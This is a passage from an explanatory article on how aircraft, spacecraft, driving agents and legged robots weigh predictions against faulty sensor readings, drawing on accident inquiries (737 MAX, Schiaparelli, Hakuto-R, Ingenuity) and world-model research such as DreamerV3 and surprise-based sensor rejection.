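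The cause of a crash is also often uncertain. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or established that any camera limitation played a part. The crash therefore can't yet be counted as a vision failure.

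The largest gap in the data is the number of miles driven in poor visibility. Suppose FSD had covered a billion miles during the period of the nine crashes. If 1 per cent of those miles were in serious glare, fog or dust, the rate would be nine crashes per 10 million miles, and if the share were 0.1 per cent, it would be nine per million. A fair comparison would also need human drivers' crash rate in the same conditions, which differs from their average rate. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility.

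## What accident reports from aircraft and spacecraft show

Aircraft and spacecraft have used predictive models for decades. Engineers write these models by hand, as equations for how the craft moves under gravity, thrust and air resistance. The software works much like the Bayes filter, correcting each prediction with the next reading. The engineers also have to decide in advance what the software should do when a prediction and a reading disagree. Such decisions contributed to the loss of at least two landers, and in one of those cases the software rejected correct readings from a sensor.

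### Boeing 737 MAX: two sensors, one of them in use

The Boeing 737 MAX has a small vane on each side of its nose that turns with the airflow. The vanes measure the *angle of attack*, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when the measured angle was high. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' final report, which lists nine contributing factors. One is that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

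On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (Australian safety bureau, ATSB, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). Bellamy (2019) reports that investigators found a misaligned sensor, along with failures in training, reporting and certification. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded with an emergency directive that gave pilots a procedure for regaining control of the tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch. The directive's text on the US Department of Transportation's website cites Boeing's analysis of what one erroneously high sensor reading could do.

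Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, a little over four months after the first accident. The two crashes killed 346 people. Ethiopian investigators concluded that electrical faults had disabled the sensor's heater and so corrupted its readings, but the NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. According to the Ethiopian report, the false readings made MCAS pitch the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the ground.

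In each accident, only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes malfunctioned and gave corrupted readings. The other vane also measured the angle of attack, but MCAS did not use its readings.

### Working out a sensor's value from other measurements

Comparing two vanes can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. A third value, computed from other instruments, can settle that. When an aircraft flies with its wings level through still air, its angle of attack is roughly the angle of its nose above the horizon minus the angle at which it is climbing:

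angle of attack ≈ pitch − climb angle, where sin(climb angle) = vertical speed / airspeed

Suppose the nose points 10 degrees up while the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second and climbs at 10 metres per second. The climb angle is 5.7 degrees, so the angle of attack should be about 4.3 degrees. If the left vane reads 25 degrees and the right vane 5, the left one is almost certainly faulty.

The estimate is only approximate. An upward gust of 5 metres per second would raise the true angle by almost 3 degrees, so the software has to allow differences of a few degrees and will miss small faults. The other instruments must also be independent of the vane. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that a bad vane can corrupt the airspeed and altitude data too, and an estimate based on those data would include some of the error. Satellite positioning avoids this problem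 but measures ground speed rather than airspeed. In the example, ignoring a headwind of 10 metres per second would shift the result by about 0.6 degrees, which is small compared with a fault of 20 degrees.

US law now requires something of this kind. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) states that every 737 MAX must have a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system" and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents. The deadlines run from the date the FAA certified the largest model, the 737-10, which was 20 October 2026 according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). Newly certificated aircraft must therefore comply from October 2027 and the existing fleet by October 2029.

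It is less clear whether the required system computes an independent angle. The word "synthetic" suggests that it does, and Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* called it a third source of angle-of-attack data. Boeing, however, describes five software monitors that check whether each vane moves as it should, and does not mention a third value. For example, the vane should swing briefly to a high angle at liftoff and settle near zero once the aircraft has built up speed. A bird strike can turn the vane to a very high angle and cut off its anti-icing current. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its reading or substitutes a default value, and an alert tells the pilots which side has failed.

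Each monitor is in effect a small predictive model of the sensor, and the bird-strike check shows how useful a second signal can be. The Fear of Landing blog post *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that a warning panel showed the left vane's heater had failed at the same time as the false angle appeared. Software could have detected that coincidence whether the cause was a bird or an electrical fault. If the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was merely misaligned, its heater would have given no such clue, but a vane with a large constant error would not have settled near zero.

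Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and say that the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own result, and it is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure if the engineers designed the monitors with the old ones in mind. Boeing gives no figure for how often the monitors would reject a good reading.

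### Schiaparelli: an altitude below the ground

Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars, calculated its orientation by adding up the rotation that its motion sensor measured. It then combined that orientation with a radar measurement of the distance to the ground to calculate its altitude. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of ESA's inquiry report, reconstructs how these calculations went wrong on 19 October 2016.

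When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor saturated. A saturated reading means only that the lander is turning at least that fast. The software treated the reading as the true rate for as long as the sensor's saturation warning lasted, even though the lander was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. As a result, its estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is almost upside down.

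The project team had believed the warning would last only 15 milliseconds. If the limit was, say, 180 degrees per second, a warning that short would have added less than 3 degrees of error, whereas an error of 165 degrees takes about nine-tenths of a second to build up. Nobody had measured the duration when the team accepted the sensor from its supplier. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter warning, in which case the other weaknesses in the design would probably never have been discovered.

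| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Software triggers the parachute |
| 14:46:19 | Radar starts and works correctly |
| 14:46:46 | Software begins to use the radar despite the mismatch |
| 14:46:49 | Lander releases its parachute |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters fire |
| 14:46:54 | Software switches the thrusters off, about 3.7 km up |
| 14:47:28 | Lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

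The radar measured distance along the lander's axis, so the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the lander's tilt to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, which turns a true altitude of 3.7 kilometres into about 3.6 kilometres below ground.

The software compared the radar with the motion sensor, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But the engineers had planned only for a faulty radar. Since the lander could not land without radar, the software accepted the radar readings anyway and combined them with the false orientation.

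The thrusters were supposed to stop once the lander's combined energy from height and speed fell below a limit. At 3.6 kilometres below ground on Mars, the height term is about −13 kilojoules per kilogram. The speed term would be only 11 even at the final impact speed, so the total was negative and the thrusters stopped as soon as the software allowed. They fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

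A check for physical possibility would have exposed the error. The inquiry recommended checking that the altitude was not negative, that it had not dropped from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second, and that the lander was not accelerating downwards faster than gravity allows. The radar echoes from the ground were also evidence of the error, because an upside-down lander would not have received them. To land the craft, the software would have needed a fallback as well as a way to reject the altitude. The inquiry believed a fallback was possible because the radar could have been used to work out the lander's tilt.

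The software needed to treat the craft's orientation as uncertain, which did not require a learned world model. If it had handled the saturated reading as a lower limit, it would have allowed for a wider range of orientations, and the radar data could have corrected its estimate.

ESA's simulations did not reveal the problem before the flight because their parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy's area. The inquiry found that this pulsing alone could explain the fast swinging, and wrote of the simulator that "One mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything". When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) later ran its more detailed model, many of the runs exceeded the sensor's limit.

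### Hakuto-R: a correct reading, rejected

Hakuto-R Mission 1, a Moon lander built by the Japanese company ispace, began its descent from about 100 kilometres up on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. Its software filtered out any altimeter reading too far from the expected altitude, a sensible precaution because a broken altimeter could have disrupted the landing.

On the way to the landing site, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground drops about 3 kilometres. The measured altitude correctly rose sharply. According to ispace (2023), the software classified the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the altimeter's readings from then on. The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, but it estimated its altitude at zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

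The newsletter Moon Monday, drawing on the company's briefing, also reports that the laser altimeter was correct and the filter was wrong. The 3-kilometre cliff explains only part of the 5-kilometre error. Presumably the estimate drifted further, or the ground elsewhere also differed from the expected terrain, and the software could not correct either error without the altimeter.

ispace had changed the landing site after a design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The model may have been quite good at predicting the lander's motion. A lander cannot jump 3 kilometres in a moment, but its height above the ground can change by that much when the ground does. A filter that tracked the craft's position and the height of the terrain separately could have attributed the jump to the terrain.

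### Where to set the rejection threshold

A filter of this kind usually compares a disagreement with the size of disagreement that it should expect. Suppose the software predicts an altitude of 10,000 metres with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 100 metres, and the altimeter's typical error is 20 metres. The expected disagreement is then √(100² + 20²), or 102 metres. If the software rejects readings that differ from the prediction by more than five times this amount, the threshold is 510 metres. (These figures are invented, as ispace's account gives none.)

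With ten readings a second and normally distributed errors, a threshold of three times the typical disagreement would reject a correct reading about every 37 seconds, compared with once every two days at five times. But the looser threshold also accepts more faulty readings. If the altimeter reads 400 metres too high, the filter accepts the reading. That one reading shifts the estimate by about 385 metres, because the altimeter is normally the more precise source.

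The 3,000-metre jump at the cliff is 29 times the typical difference between measurement and prediction, so the filter rejects it. Engineers could make the filter accept larger jumps by increasing the prediction's estimated error to allow for unexpected terrain.

| Typical terrain error allowed for | Threshold | Real jump of 3,000 m | Altimeter fault of 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 m | Rejected | Rejected |
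| 300 m | 1,580 m | Rejected | Accepted |
| 1,000 m | 5,030 m | Accepted | Accepted |

Any threshold loose enough to accept the jump in measured altitude at the cliff would also accept the fault, because the faulty reading differs less from the predicted one. Software that relies too heavily on its sensors accepts bad readings, as MCAS did, and software that relies too heavily on its model rejects good ones, as Hakuto-R's did. Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. A better prediction reduces both. If the software has a map that includes the cliff, it can predict the jump and keep the strict threshold for everything else.

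The filter can also recover with time. Without accepted readings, its prediction becomes less certain, so the threshold should widen. If the typical error in the predicted speed is 2 metres per second, the threshold grows from 510 to about 3,000 metres in five minutes, and the filter would then accept the altimeter again. This recovery works only if the software keeps testing new readings after rejecting earlier ones, and it may come too late for a lander with limited fuel.

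Checking whether the rejected readings make sense as a series would be faster. After the cliff, a working altimeter reports an altitude that falls at the rate the model predicts. Suppose that, before this check, an altimeter fault is ten times as likely as an unmapped cliff, and that each reading from a faulty altimeter has a one in five chance of matching the predicted fall. After three matching readings, the odds are 12.5 to 1 in favour of the cliff. This calculation assumes that the readings are independent. A fault that adds the same error to every reading would pass the test, and only a map or another instrument could reveal it.

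The same trade-off arises in learned world models that discount surprising observations.

### Ingenuity: a clear picture of smooth sand

NASA's Ingenuity, a small helicopter that flew on Mars, estimated its speed by using a downward-facing camera to track rocks, ridges and other features from one image to the next. At a height of 12 metres, for example, a feature that shifts by 1 degree between two images means the helicopter has moved about 21 centimetres. The method needs features that the software can find again in the next image, and NASA designed it for pebbly, flat ground.

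On its 72nd and last flight, on 18 January 2024, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity flew over steep sand ripples with few features. General Aviation News (2024), citing NASA's findings, reports that about 20 seconds after take-off the software could not find enough features to track. Photographs taken afterwards suggest that the helicopter was moving sideways at high speed when it touched down.

This was missing information, even though the camera may have been working properly. A sharp image of smooth sand has few features from which to measure speed, so a degradation detector that looks only for glare or dirt would have found nothing wrong. The software could instead have estimated the speed from measured accelerations, but small errors add up. If the accelerometer is off by 0.05 metres per second squared, the estimated speed is wrong by 1 metre per second after 20 seconds.

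A richer model might have predicted where the camera would be of little use, though it could not have found features that were not there. According to NASA, Ingenuity had photographed its widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless ground on its 70th flight, less than a month earlier. A planner with a model of its own camera could have treated such ground as a hazard and chosen another route or landing place. Otherwise the remedy is another sensor, such as a radar like Schiaparelli's, which measured speed over the ground directly.

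The explanation is somewhat uncertain. In NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*, Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, calls the lack of texture the most likely of several scenarios that fit the data. SpaceNews quotes him as saying that steep slopes may also have contributed. The software assumed flat ground, so a slope could cause errors in its estimate of the distance to the ground, and therefore of its speed.

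### Moon landings in 2024 and 2025

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025 because its laser altimeter supplied valid readings too late. ispace (2025) blamed the altimeter hardware and cleared the guidance software. The most likely explanation was that the instrument had deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended 193 metres above the surface, with the lander travelling at 42 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it would have had to slow by about 4.6 metres per second squared, in addition to overcoming lunar gravity.

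Software with a good prediction of the altitude could have detected that the first reading was overdue and started braking without it. But Mission 1 braked on a predicted altitude and ran out of fuel 5 kilometres above the surface. The company chose to reconsider its sensors and expand its tests, at an estimated cost of up to 1.5 billion yen over its next two missions.

Athena, a lander from the US company Intuitive Machines, toppled over near the Moon's south pole in March 2025. SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2’s Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025) gives the company's three explanations. The laser altimeter's signal was noisy and distorted, low sunlight cast long shadows, and the craters did not look as expected. Athena's cameras navigated by recognising craters from images that a spacecraft had taken from 100 kilometres up, and those images did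 not show accurately how the craters would look from lower down in that light. So the sensor and the model were both unreliable, and neither was a sound basis for correcting the other. (This account comes from the chief executive on an earnings call, which is weaker evidence than an inquiry report.)

In February 2024 the company's previous lander, Odysseus, had no working laser altimeter because of a wiring error before launch. It landed harder than planned, broke a leg and came to rest at an angle of 30 degrees, but according to Astronomy's *IM-2 lands on the Moon but its status is uncertain*, its instruments still collected some data. Odysseus shows that a lander can reach the surface in working order, if only just, by estimating its altitude from other instruments. One landing each, at different sites, is too little evidence to tell whether a noisy altimeter is worse than none.

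## Experiments with a world model running inside the machine

The landers' software compared each reading with a prediction from equations that engineers had written by hand. A learned world model can make the same comparison, but its neural network learns from experience how the surroundings change and how much each observation should shift the estimate. The experiments most relevant to the car in the sun use a learned world model called DreamerV3.

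### How DreamerV3 keeps track of its surroundings

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3 as a general method for learning tasks by trial and error. With one fixed configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Its world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. "Recurrent" means the network takes its own earlier output as input, which gives it a memory.

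At each time step the model performs three operations:

1. *Carry the history forward.* A network combines the old history h, the old latent sample z and the last action a into a new history: h′ = f(h, z, a).
2. *Predict.* Before the new observation arrives, a second network uses the new history alone to produce a probability distribution p(z′ | h′) over the next latent sample.
3. *Correct.* An encoder takes the history and the new observation x′, produces a corrected distribution q(z′ | h′, x′) and draws z′ from it.

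The history and the sample together form the latent state, from which the policy chooses an action. For the car, the history might record a vehicle 30 metres ahead at the same speed. The prediction would then give higher probability to latent values that correspond to a similar gap, and the encoder would adjust them to fit the camera image. To imagine a future, the model skips the third operation and draws z′ from the prediction instead. The policy learns from these imagined sequences, each 16 steps long.

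Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The *prediction loss* measures how badly the model reconstructs the image, the reward and whether the task continues from the latent state. The other two both measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corrected distribution q and the prediction p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z′) · ln( q(z′) / p(z′) ), summed over all values of z′

The divergence is zero if the observation changed nothing, and large if the correction gives a high probability to values to which the prediction gave a low one. The *dynamics loss* changes only the predictor, to bring its predictions closer to the corrections. The *representation loss* changes only the encoder, to make its corrections easier to predict, and has a tenth of the weight of the other two losses. The model could make both divergences tiny by leaving everything informative out of the latent state, so training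 stops reducing them once they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

### Where it departs from a Bayes filter

The predicting and correcting operations correspond to the two steps of the Bayes filter. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (Islam and Huber, 2026) compares the scheme to a nonlinear Kalman filter, a version of the Bayes filter that engineers use for tracking and navigation.

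But a Bayes filter corrects its estimate by weighing each observation with an explicit observation function O, whereas DreamerV3's encoder maps the history and the image directly to a corrected distribution. The model does learn something like O, because its decoder predicts the image from a latent state, but the correction doesn't use the decoder. The model therefore has to train on degraded images before it can discount a white frame.

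DreamerV3 also carries forward a single sample instead of the whole distribution. Suppose the corrected distribution gives a probability of 0.87 to a vehicle being ahead. The sample will represent an empty road 13% of the time, and the next history will build on that sample. The older history may still contain enough information about the vehicle to correct the error, but a Bayes filter would have kept both possibilities with their exact weights.

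The contents of the latent state differ too. In a Bayes filter, an engineer decides which quantities to track. DreamerV3 has to reconstruct its images, so, as *MuDreamer* (2024) points out, its latent state must hold all the information about the observation, including clouds, shadows and lens flare.

Both distributions include a 1 per cent uniform component, so no latent value ever has a probability of zero. Hafner and colleagues added this to keep the training stable, but it also means that no prediction is too certain for an observation to overturn.

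### Keeping the sensors that cause the least surprise

The divergence between correction and prediction measures surprise, and DreamerV3 can calculate it for every observation with little computation. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which sensors to ignore.

In the earlier glare example, when the detector outputs "nothing", a filter that assumes clear air lowers the probability of a vehicle from 0.9 to 0.16, a surprise of 1.5 nats. A filter that allows for glare lowers it only to 0.87, a surprise of 0.005 nats. High surprise can therefore indicate that the model doesn't describe the sensor's current behavior well. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' simulated driving and navigation tasks, surprise rose with the strength of the artificial noise.

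The method first runs the encoder on each sensor alone, with the others set to zero, and ranks the sensors by surprise. It then removes them one by one, starting with the most surprising, and recalculates the surprise each time. The agent acts on the latent state with the lowest surprise. With seven sensors, this takes 14 runs of the encoder per time step, compared with 128 for an exhaustive search of all subsets, and the scores were usually about as good. A missing sensor would also raise the surprise if the model had been trained only with every sensor present, so training hides a random number of sensors at each step, from none to all but one.

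The main tests took place in the CARLA driving simulator, where the agent had to handle a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road. All were closed-loop. Zollicoffer and colleagues damaged up to five of the agent's sensors with random noise, flickering brightness or contrast, glare that turned the whole frame white, or a delay that repeated old frames. They compared their agent with three others:

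- an ordinary DreamerV3 agent
- the same agent with random noise added to its training data
- the Random Masked Encoder, which also trains with hidden sensors but has no way of deciding which ones to hide later

The main scores appear in graphs. The ordinary agent's scores often fell to near zero or below as failures accumulated, while those of the agent that selected its sensors by surprise declined only mildly. On random noise, the surprise-based agent matched the agent that had trained on such noise. The Random Masked Encoder varied less than the ordinary agent but remained sensitive to glare and delay.

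Delay reduced every agent's score, including the new method's. This is roughly as expected, since an old frame looks normal and differs only a little from the model's prediction for the present.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a simple robot must reach a goal or press buttons without entering hazardous areas. The robot had three cameras with overlapping views, and the researchers corrupted the images with noise, flicker, glare or blocked regions. Their agent scored highest under these failures, and its ratio of score to safety violations was competitive with those of the other agents.

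These tests were easier because at least one sensor always stayed clean. Four of the seven "sensors" in CARLA were also top-down maps drawn by the simulator, according to the supplement to *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*. One showed the road and the surrounding vehicles, another added traffic lights and signs, and the fullest contained everything the simulator could label. No real car has such a view. If one of the fuller maps stayed clean, the agent had lost much less information than "five failed sensors" suggests. The results are good evidence that surprise can identify a damaged channel among healthy ones, but not evidence of what happens when the sun blinds every forward camera at once.

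### One camera: accept, repair or reject

An agent with a single camera has no second channel to use when the image is flawed. It first checks whether the image looks normal and, if so, accepts it. Otherwise, it tries to repair the image with its world model and checks again. If the repaired image also fails, the agent rejects it and continues on its prediction alone, which Zollicoffer and colleagues call predictive mode. It checks every new frame in the same way, and when one passes after a period of prediction, it realigns its latent state with that frame.

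The model encodes and reconstructs each image without any history, and the check scores the image by its average difference from the reconstruction. Although the paper's title refers to surprise, this score is not the divergence. The threshold is five standard deviations above the average score for driving with undamaged images. A white frame fails the check because the model never learned to reconstruct one.

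Zollicoffer and colleagues compared this method on the four-lane road with an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, a simple image filter and HRSSM, a world model designed to suppress irrelevant detail. Rejection had the highest scores for every type of damage. They also tried using the divergence itself, or a separate classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without random noise, to decide when to reject. The average scores below are for tests with 75 and 87.5 per cent of the frames damaged.

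| Damage | Surprise, 75% | Classifier, 75% | Surprise, 87.5% | Classifier, 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 242 | 572 | 164 | 391 |
| Colour fringes | 106 | −188 | −18 | −439 |
| Flicker | 72 | −466 | 39 | −1,237 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 | 55 | −717 |
| Blocked regions | 276 | 484 | 258 | 229 |

The classifier was clearly better at the damage it had trained on but very bad at glare, which it had never encountered. The divergence needed no examples of damage, but its scores were modest and varied a lot. With glare in 75 per cent of the frames, they averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 131.

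The prediction also seems useful for repairing images. Blending the camera image with the image that the world model expected gave a higher average score than a general-purpose image restorer in nine of ten comparisons. At the lower of two strengths of glare, blending averaged 466 and the restorer 309. Scores again varied too much between runs for any single comparison to be decisive, but an advantage for blending makes sense because the restorer uses only the damaged frame, while the world model also uses earlier ones.

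Zollicoffer and colleagues applied the same procedure to Nvidia's Cosmos, a much larger world model that predicts video directly. They damaged 75 per cent of a video of a robot arm pouring a liquid and scored how clear, smooth and consistent the predicted continuation looked. Rejection raised the average score from 0.755 to 0.810, and from 0.726 to 0.809 with glare. No robot acted on these predictions, and a continuation could score well even if it showed the liquid in the wrong place.

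### How long prediction alone can last

Zollicoffer and colleagues don't report how long their agent could drive in predictive mode, but the share of damaged frames allows a rough estimate. If a test damages each frame independently with a probability of 0.75, the damaged stretches last 4 frames on average, or 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second. With a probability of 0.875, they last 8 frames, or 0.8 seconds. Both averages are well within the couple of seconds for which the last sighting of the lead vehicle remains useful, but low sun on a straight road can last for minutes.

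In the single-camera tests, damaging more of the frames generally reduced the scores more than damaging each one more severely. An occasional clean frame probably keeps the prediction on course, which would also explain why severity matters less once the agent is rejecting the damaged frames.

In a longer example from Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 received 5 images and the sequence of actions, and predicted the next 45 frames of a walk through a maze and of a moving four-legged robot. In the maze, the next image depends almost entirely on the agent's own actions, which the model had. On the road, however, the driver ahead can brake for reasons that appear in neither the earlier images nor the actions.

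### When the surprising thing is real

Real hazards are surprising too. If a model gives a pedestrian stepping into the road a probability of 0.001, and a clear image raises that to 0.95, the divergence is 6.4 nats, four times that of the misread glare. Any threshold on the divergence that rejects the glare would also reject the pedestrian.

A related flaw in choosing the least surprising sensors is that the more informative a sensor is at a given moment, the more likely the rule is to ignore it. In the earlier example of a camera and a radar on an ordinary stretch of road, an obstacle has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The camera is blinded and outputs "nothing", while the radar reports an object. Considering both, the car should brake. But the camera's output hardly changes the belief, so its surprise is about 0.00005 nats, compared with 0.037 for the radar. Taken literally, the rule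 keeps the blinded camera and discards the radar. A better radar, which gave a false report only once in 1,000 times, would be even more likely to be ignored, because its report would raise the probability of an obstacle to 0.49, with a surprise of 2.7 nats.

Hakuto-R's software made the same mistake with its altimeter. Zollicoffer and colleagues let engineers mark some sensors as required, so that the selection cannot drop them. That would keep the radar in use in this example, but the system would also have to accept the radar's faulty readings.

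The single-camera check is less exposed to the problem because it ignores the history and tests only whether the image resembles the training images. A pedestrian who steps out suddenly looks much like other pedestrians, so the image should pass even if the model did not predict it. An image of an overturned lorry or a flooded road may not pass, and the agent could then drive on using a prediction that still shows an ordinary road.

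Zollicoffer and colleagues answer that a policy cannot respond sensibly to input far outside its training anyway, and that letting such input into the latent state makes its behaviour unpredictable. Rejecting the input keeps the latent state stable, so that a cautious manoeuvre such as pulling over can work. They tested this in CARLA with an unfamiliar event like those that an accident or a blocked road might present. Without any special response, the agent failed every time. When it carried out a prescribed response, it failed in 63 per cent of cases, because the unfamiliar images disrupted its latent state during the manoeuvre. When it also rejected those images, it failed in 8 per cent.

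This is a real improvement, and it suggests that rejection is more useful for stopping safely than for continuing to drive. But the response was prescribed. The system still needs a way to recognise that the car should pull over, and a rejected image could mean a dirty lens or a crash ahead. A sensible design would use the surprise both to protect the latent state and as a warning signal that makes the policy slow the car. For the car in the sun, slowing down is usually right in either case.

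The experiments closest to a test of real hazards used Crafter, a simple survival game. Zollicoffer and colleagues made some cows attack like zombies and added an enemy that was missing from the agent's danger map. Selecting among six representations of the game improved the scores, but the researchers describe these experiments as outside their main scope. On the project page for *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, they likewise limit the question to whether an agent can recognise unreliable observations before it acts.

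### A robot that can feel the ground

Legged robots provide the clearest physical evidence that a learned belief can cope with bad sensor data. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes work with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that senses terrain with lidar or depth cameras and also measures its own joints and movements. Terrain sensing lets the robot prepare for a step before reaching it. But snow, tall grass and reflective floors produce false heights, and earlier robots that worked reliably outdoors mostly did not use terrain sensing.

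Training had two stages, both in simulation. A "teacher" policy first learned to walk with perfect knowledge of the terrain, the friction and the forces on the robot. A "student" then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only what the real robot could measure. The student combines both kinds of sensing over time into a belief, and a learned gate controls how much of the terrain data enters it. Through a second training loss, the student also learned to reconstruct the true terrain from that belief.

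Miki and colleagues deliberately damaged the student's terrain data. The data had the noise of normal operation in 60 per cent of training runs, had large offsets in 30 per cent, and was too noisy to be useful in 10 per cent. These many examples of how its sensors could fail taught the network roughly what the observation function O would contain.

The physical robot was then tested with misleading objects. A block of foam appeared solid in the sensor data, so the robot prepared to step onto it, but its foot sank in. The controller's belief initially matched the sensor data, but the controller lowered its height estimate on contact and kept the lower value after the foot had left the ground. With a transparent block, the estimate started at floor level and rose when the foot hit the block.

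Finally, they covered the sensors completely, so the controller received only random noise about the terrain. The robot bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate, changed its gait and climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

Terrain sensing still improved the robot's performance. The robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while an earlier controller without terrain sensing began to fail at 20. It also walked twice as fast as that controller on flat ground, at 1.2 metres per second. On a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike it did not fall once and took 78 minutes, 2 more than a hiking planner suggests for people. Later work includes *Learning Perceptive Bipedal Locomotion over Irregular Terrain*, which in 2023 applied the same type of belief to two-legged robots.

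ANYmal's controller estimates the present but does not predict the results of alternative actions, so it is not a full world model. The robot has an advantage over a car because touch gives it a second source of information that fog and glare do not affect, whereas a car cannot use touch to check for a vehicle hidden in glare. The robot's mistakes are also less serious than a car's, since a wrong guess usually causes only a stumble.

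ANYmal's controller otherwise handles missing information very well, but it has the same weakness as the car when a wrong guess could do serious harm, because it does not model ambiguity. At the edge of a narrow cliff, the terrain beyond is hidden from the robot's sensors. Miki and colleagues write that the policy treats the surface as continuing, so the robot might step off and fall. They suggest estimating the uncertainty explicitly, so that the robot could probe the ground with a foot when the uncertainty is high.

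A world model does not guarantee such robustness either. *ΔWAM* includes one and still did much worse in the simulated robot-arm tests when the camera moved.

### Training the latent state to ignore or fill in

Rejection works on the images that reach the model. Another approach is to train the latent state itself to leave out irrelevant detail. HRSSM, a comparison model in the single-camera tests, hides parts of the images during training and uses a principle called *bisimulation*: two situations should have similar latent states if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar futures. A car's policy would then receive almost identical latent states for the same traffic under two different skies. *MuDreamer* does this more directly, by learning its world model without reconstructing the pixels.

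These methods address distraction, which is a different problem from blindness. A model that ignores the pattern of clouds can still find the lead vehicle if it is in the image, but ignoring the clouds doesn't help when saturation has removed the vehicle. Zollicoffer and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work on distraction, saying that some of it covers only cases where the relevant information is always present. Rejection outscored HRSSM in their tests, which is consistent with this criticism, although they had designed rejection for the type of damage those tests used.

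Islam and Huber try to strengthen a world model's predictions by hiding a random part of each training image. If every training image shows the whole scene, the model can rely on the current image and has little need to predict well. The visible share changes at every time step, from almost nothing to almost everything, and the encoder also receives a map of which pixels are hidden. The model is trained to reconstruct only the visible pixels, so it gets no direct training signal for the hidden ones and must rely more on its predictions.

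The experiments covered four simulated control tasks, with a planner that chose actions using only the model's predictions of their outcomes. Training on images with some pixels hidden improved the results for a running cheetah, a walking figure and a reaching arm. It made no difference to balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because the pole sometimes leaves the picture anyway. A balanced mix of visibility levels worked better than mostly hidden or mostly visible images. The size of the hidden patches hardly mattered.

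Islam and Huber hid pixels only during training and gave the model complete images in every test. Their experiment supports the claim that training with missing input improves prediction, but it does not show whether the model can cope with missing input later, such as from a blocked sensor. Glare is also harder in one way, because nothing marks which pixels it has destroyed. An estimator of the damage, like the one Tao and colleagues trained for sensor fusion, might supply a map of them.

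### Planning over several predicted outcomes

Planning for a range of possible futures instead of only the most likely one can also make a policy safer when its input is bad. Suppose the errors in the predicted position of the lead vehicle follow a normal distribution, and the typical error is 1 metre after one second without a usable image, 4 metres after two and 9 after three. To be safe in 99 per cent of the predicted cases, the planner has to subtract 2.3 times the typical error from the 30-metre gap, which leaves about 28, 21 and 9 metres. The car would therefore slow down progressively without a special rule for glare.

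Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026), in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, did something similar with a full-sized off-road vehicle. Their model learns to predict a distribution of outcomes, which a planner uses to optimise the vehicle's actions in real time. They report that the vehicle regulated its own speed according to its surroundings over miles of varied terrain. The model predicted uncertainty about how the vehicle would move. In principle, the same planner could use uncertainty about what is hidden in glare, provided the model represents it. If the encoder encodes a white frame as a clear view of an empty road, the predicted distribution stays narrow and the planner will accelerate. Researchers have addressed the separate problem of whether a predicted range is wide enough by using calibrated safety margins on latent predictions.

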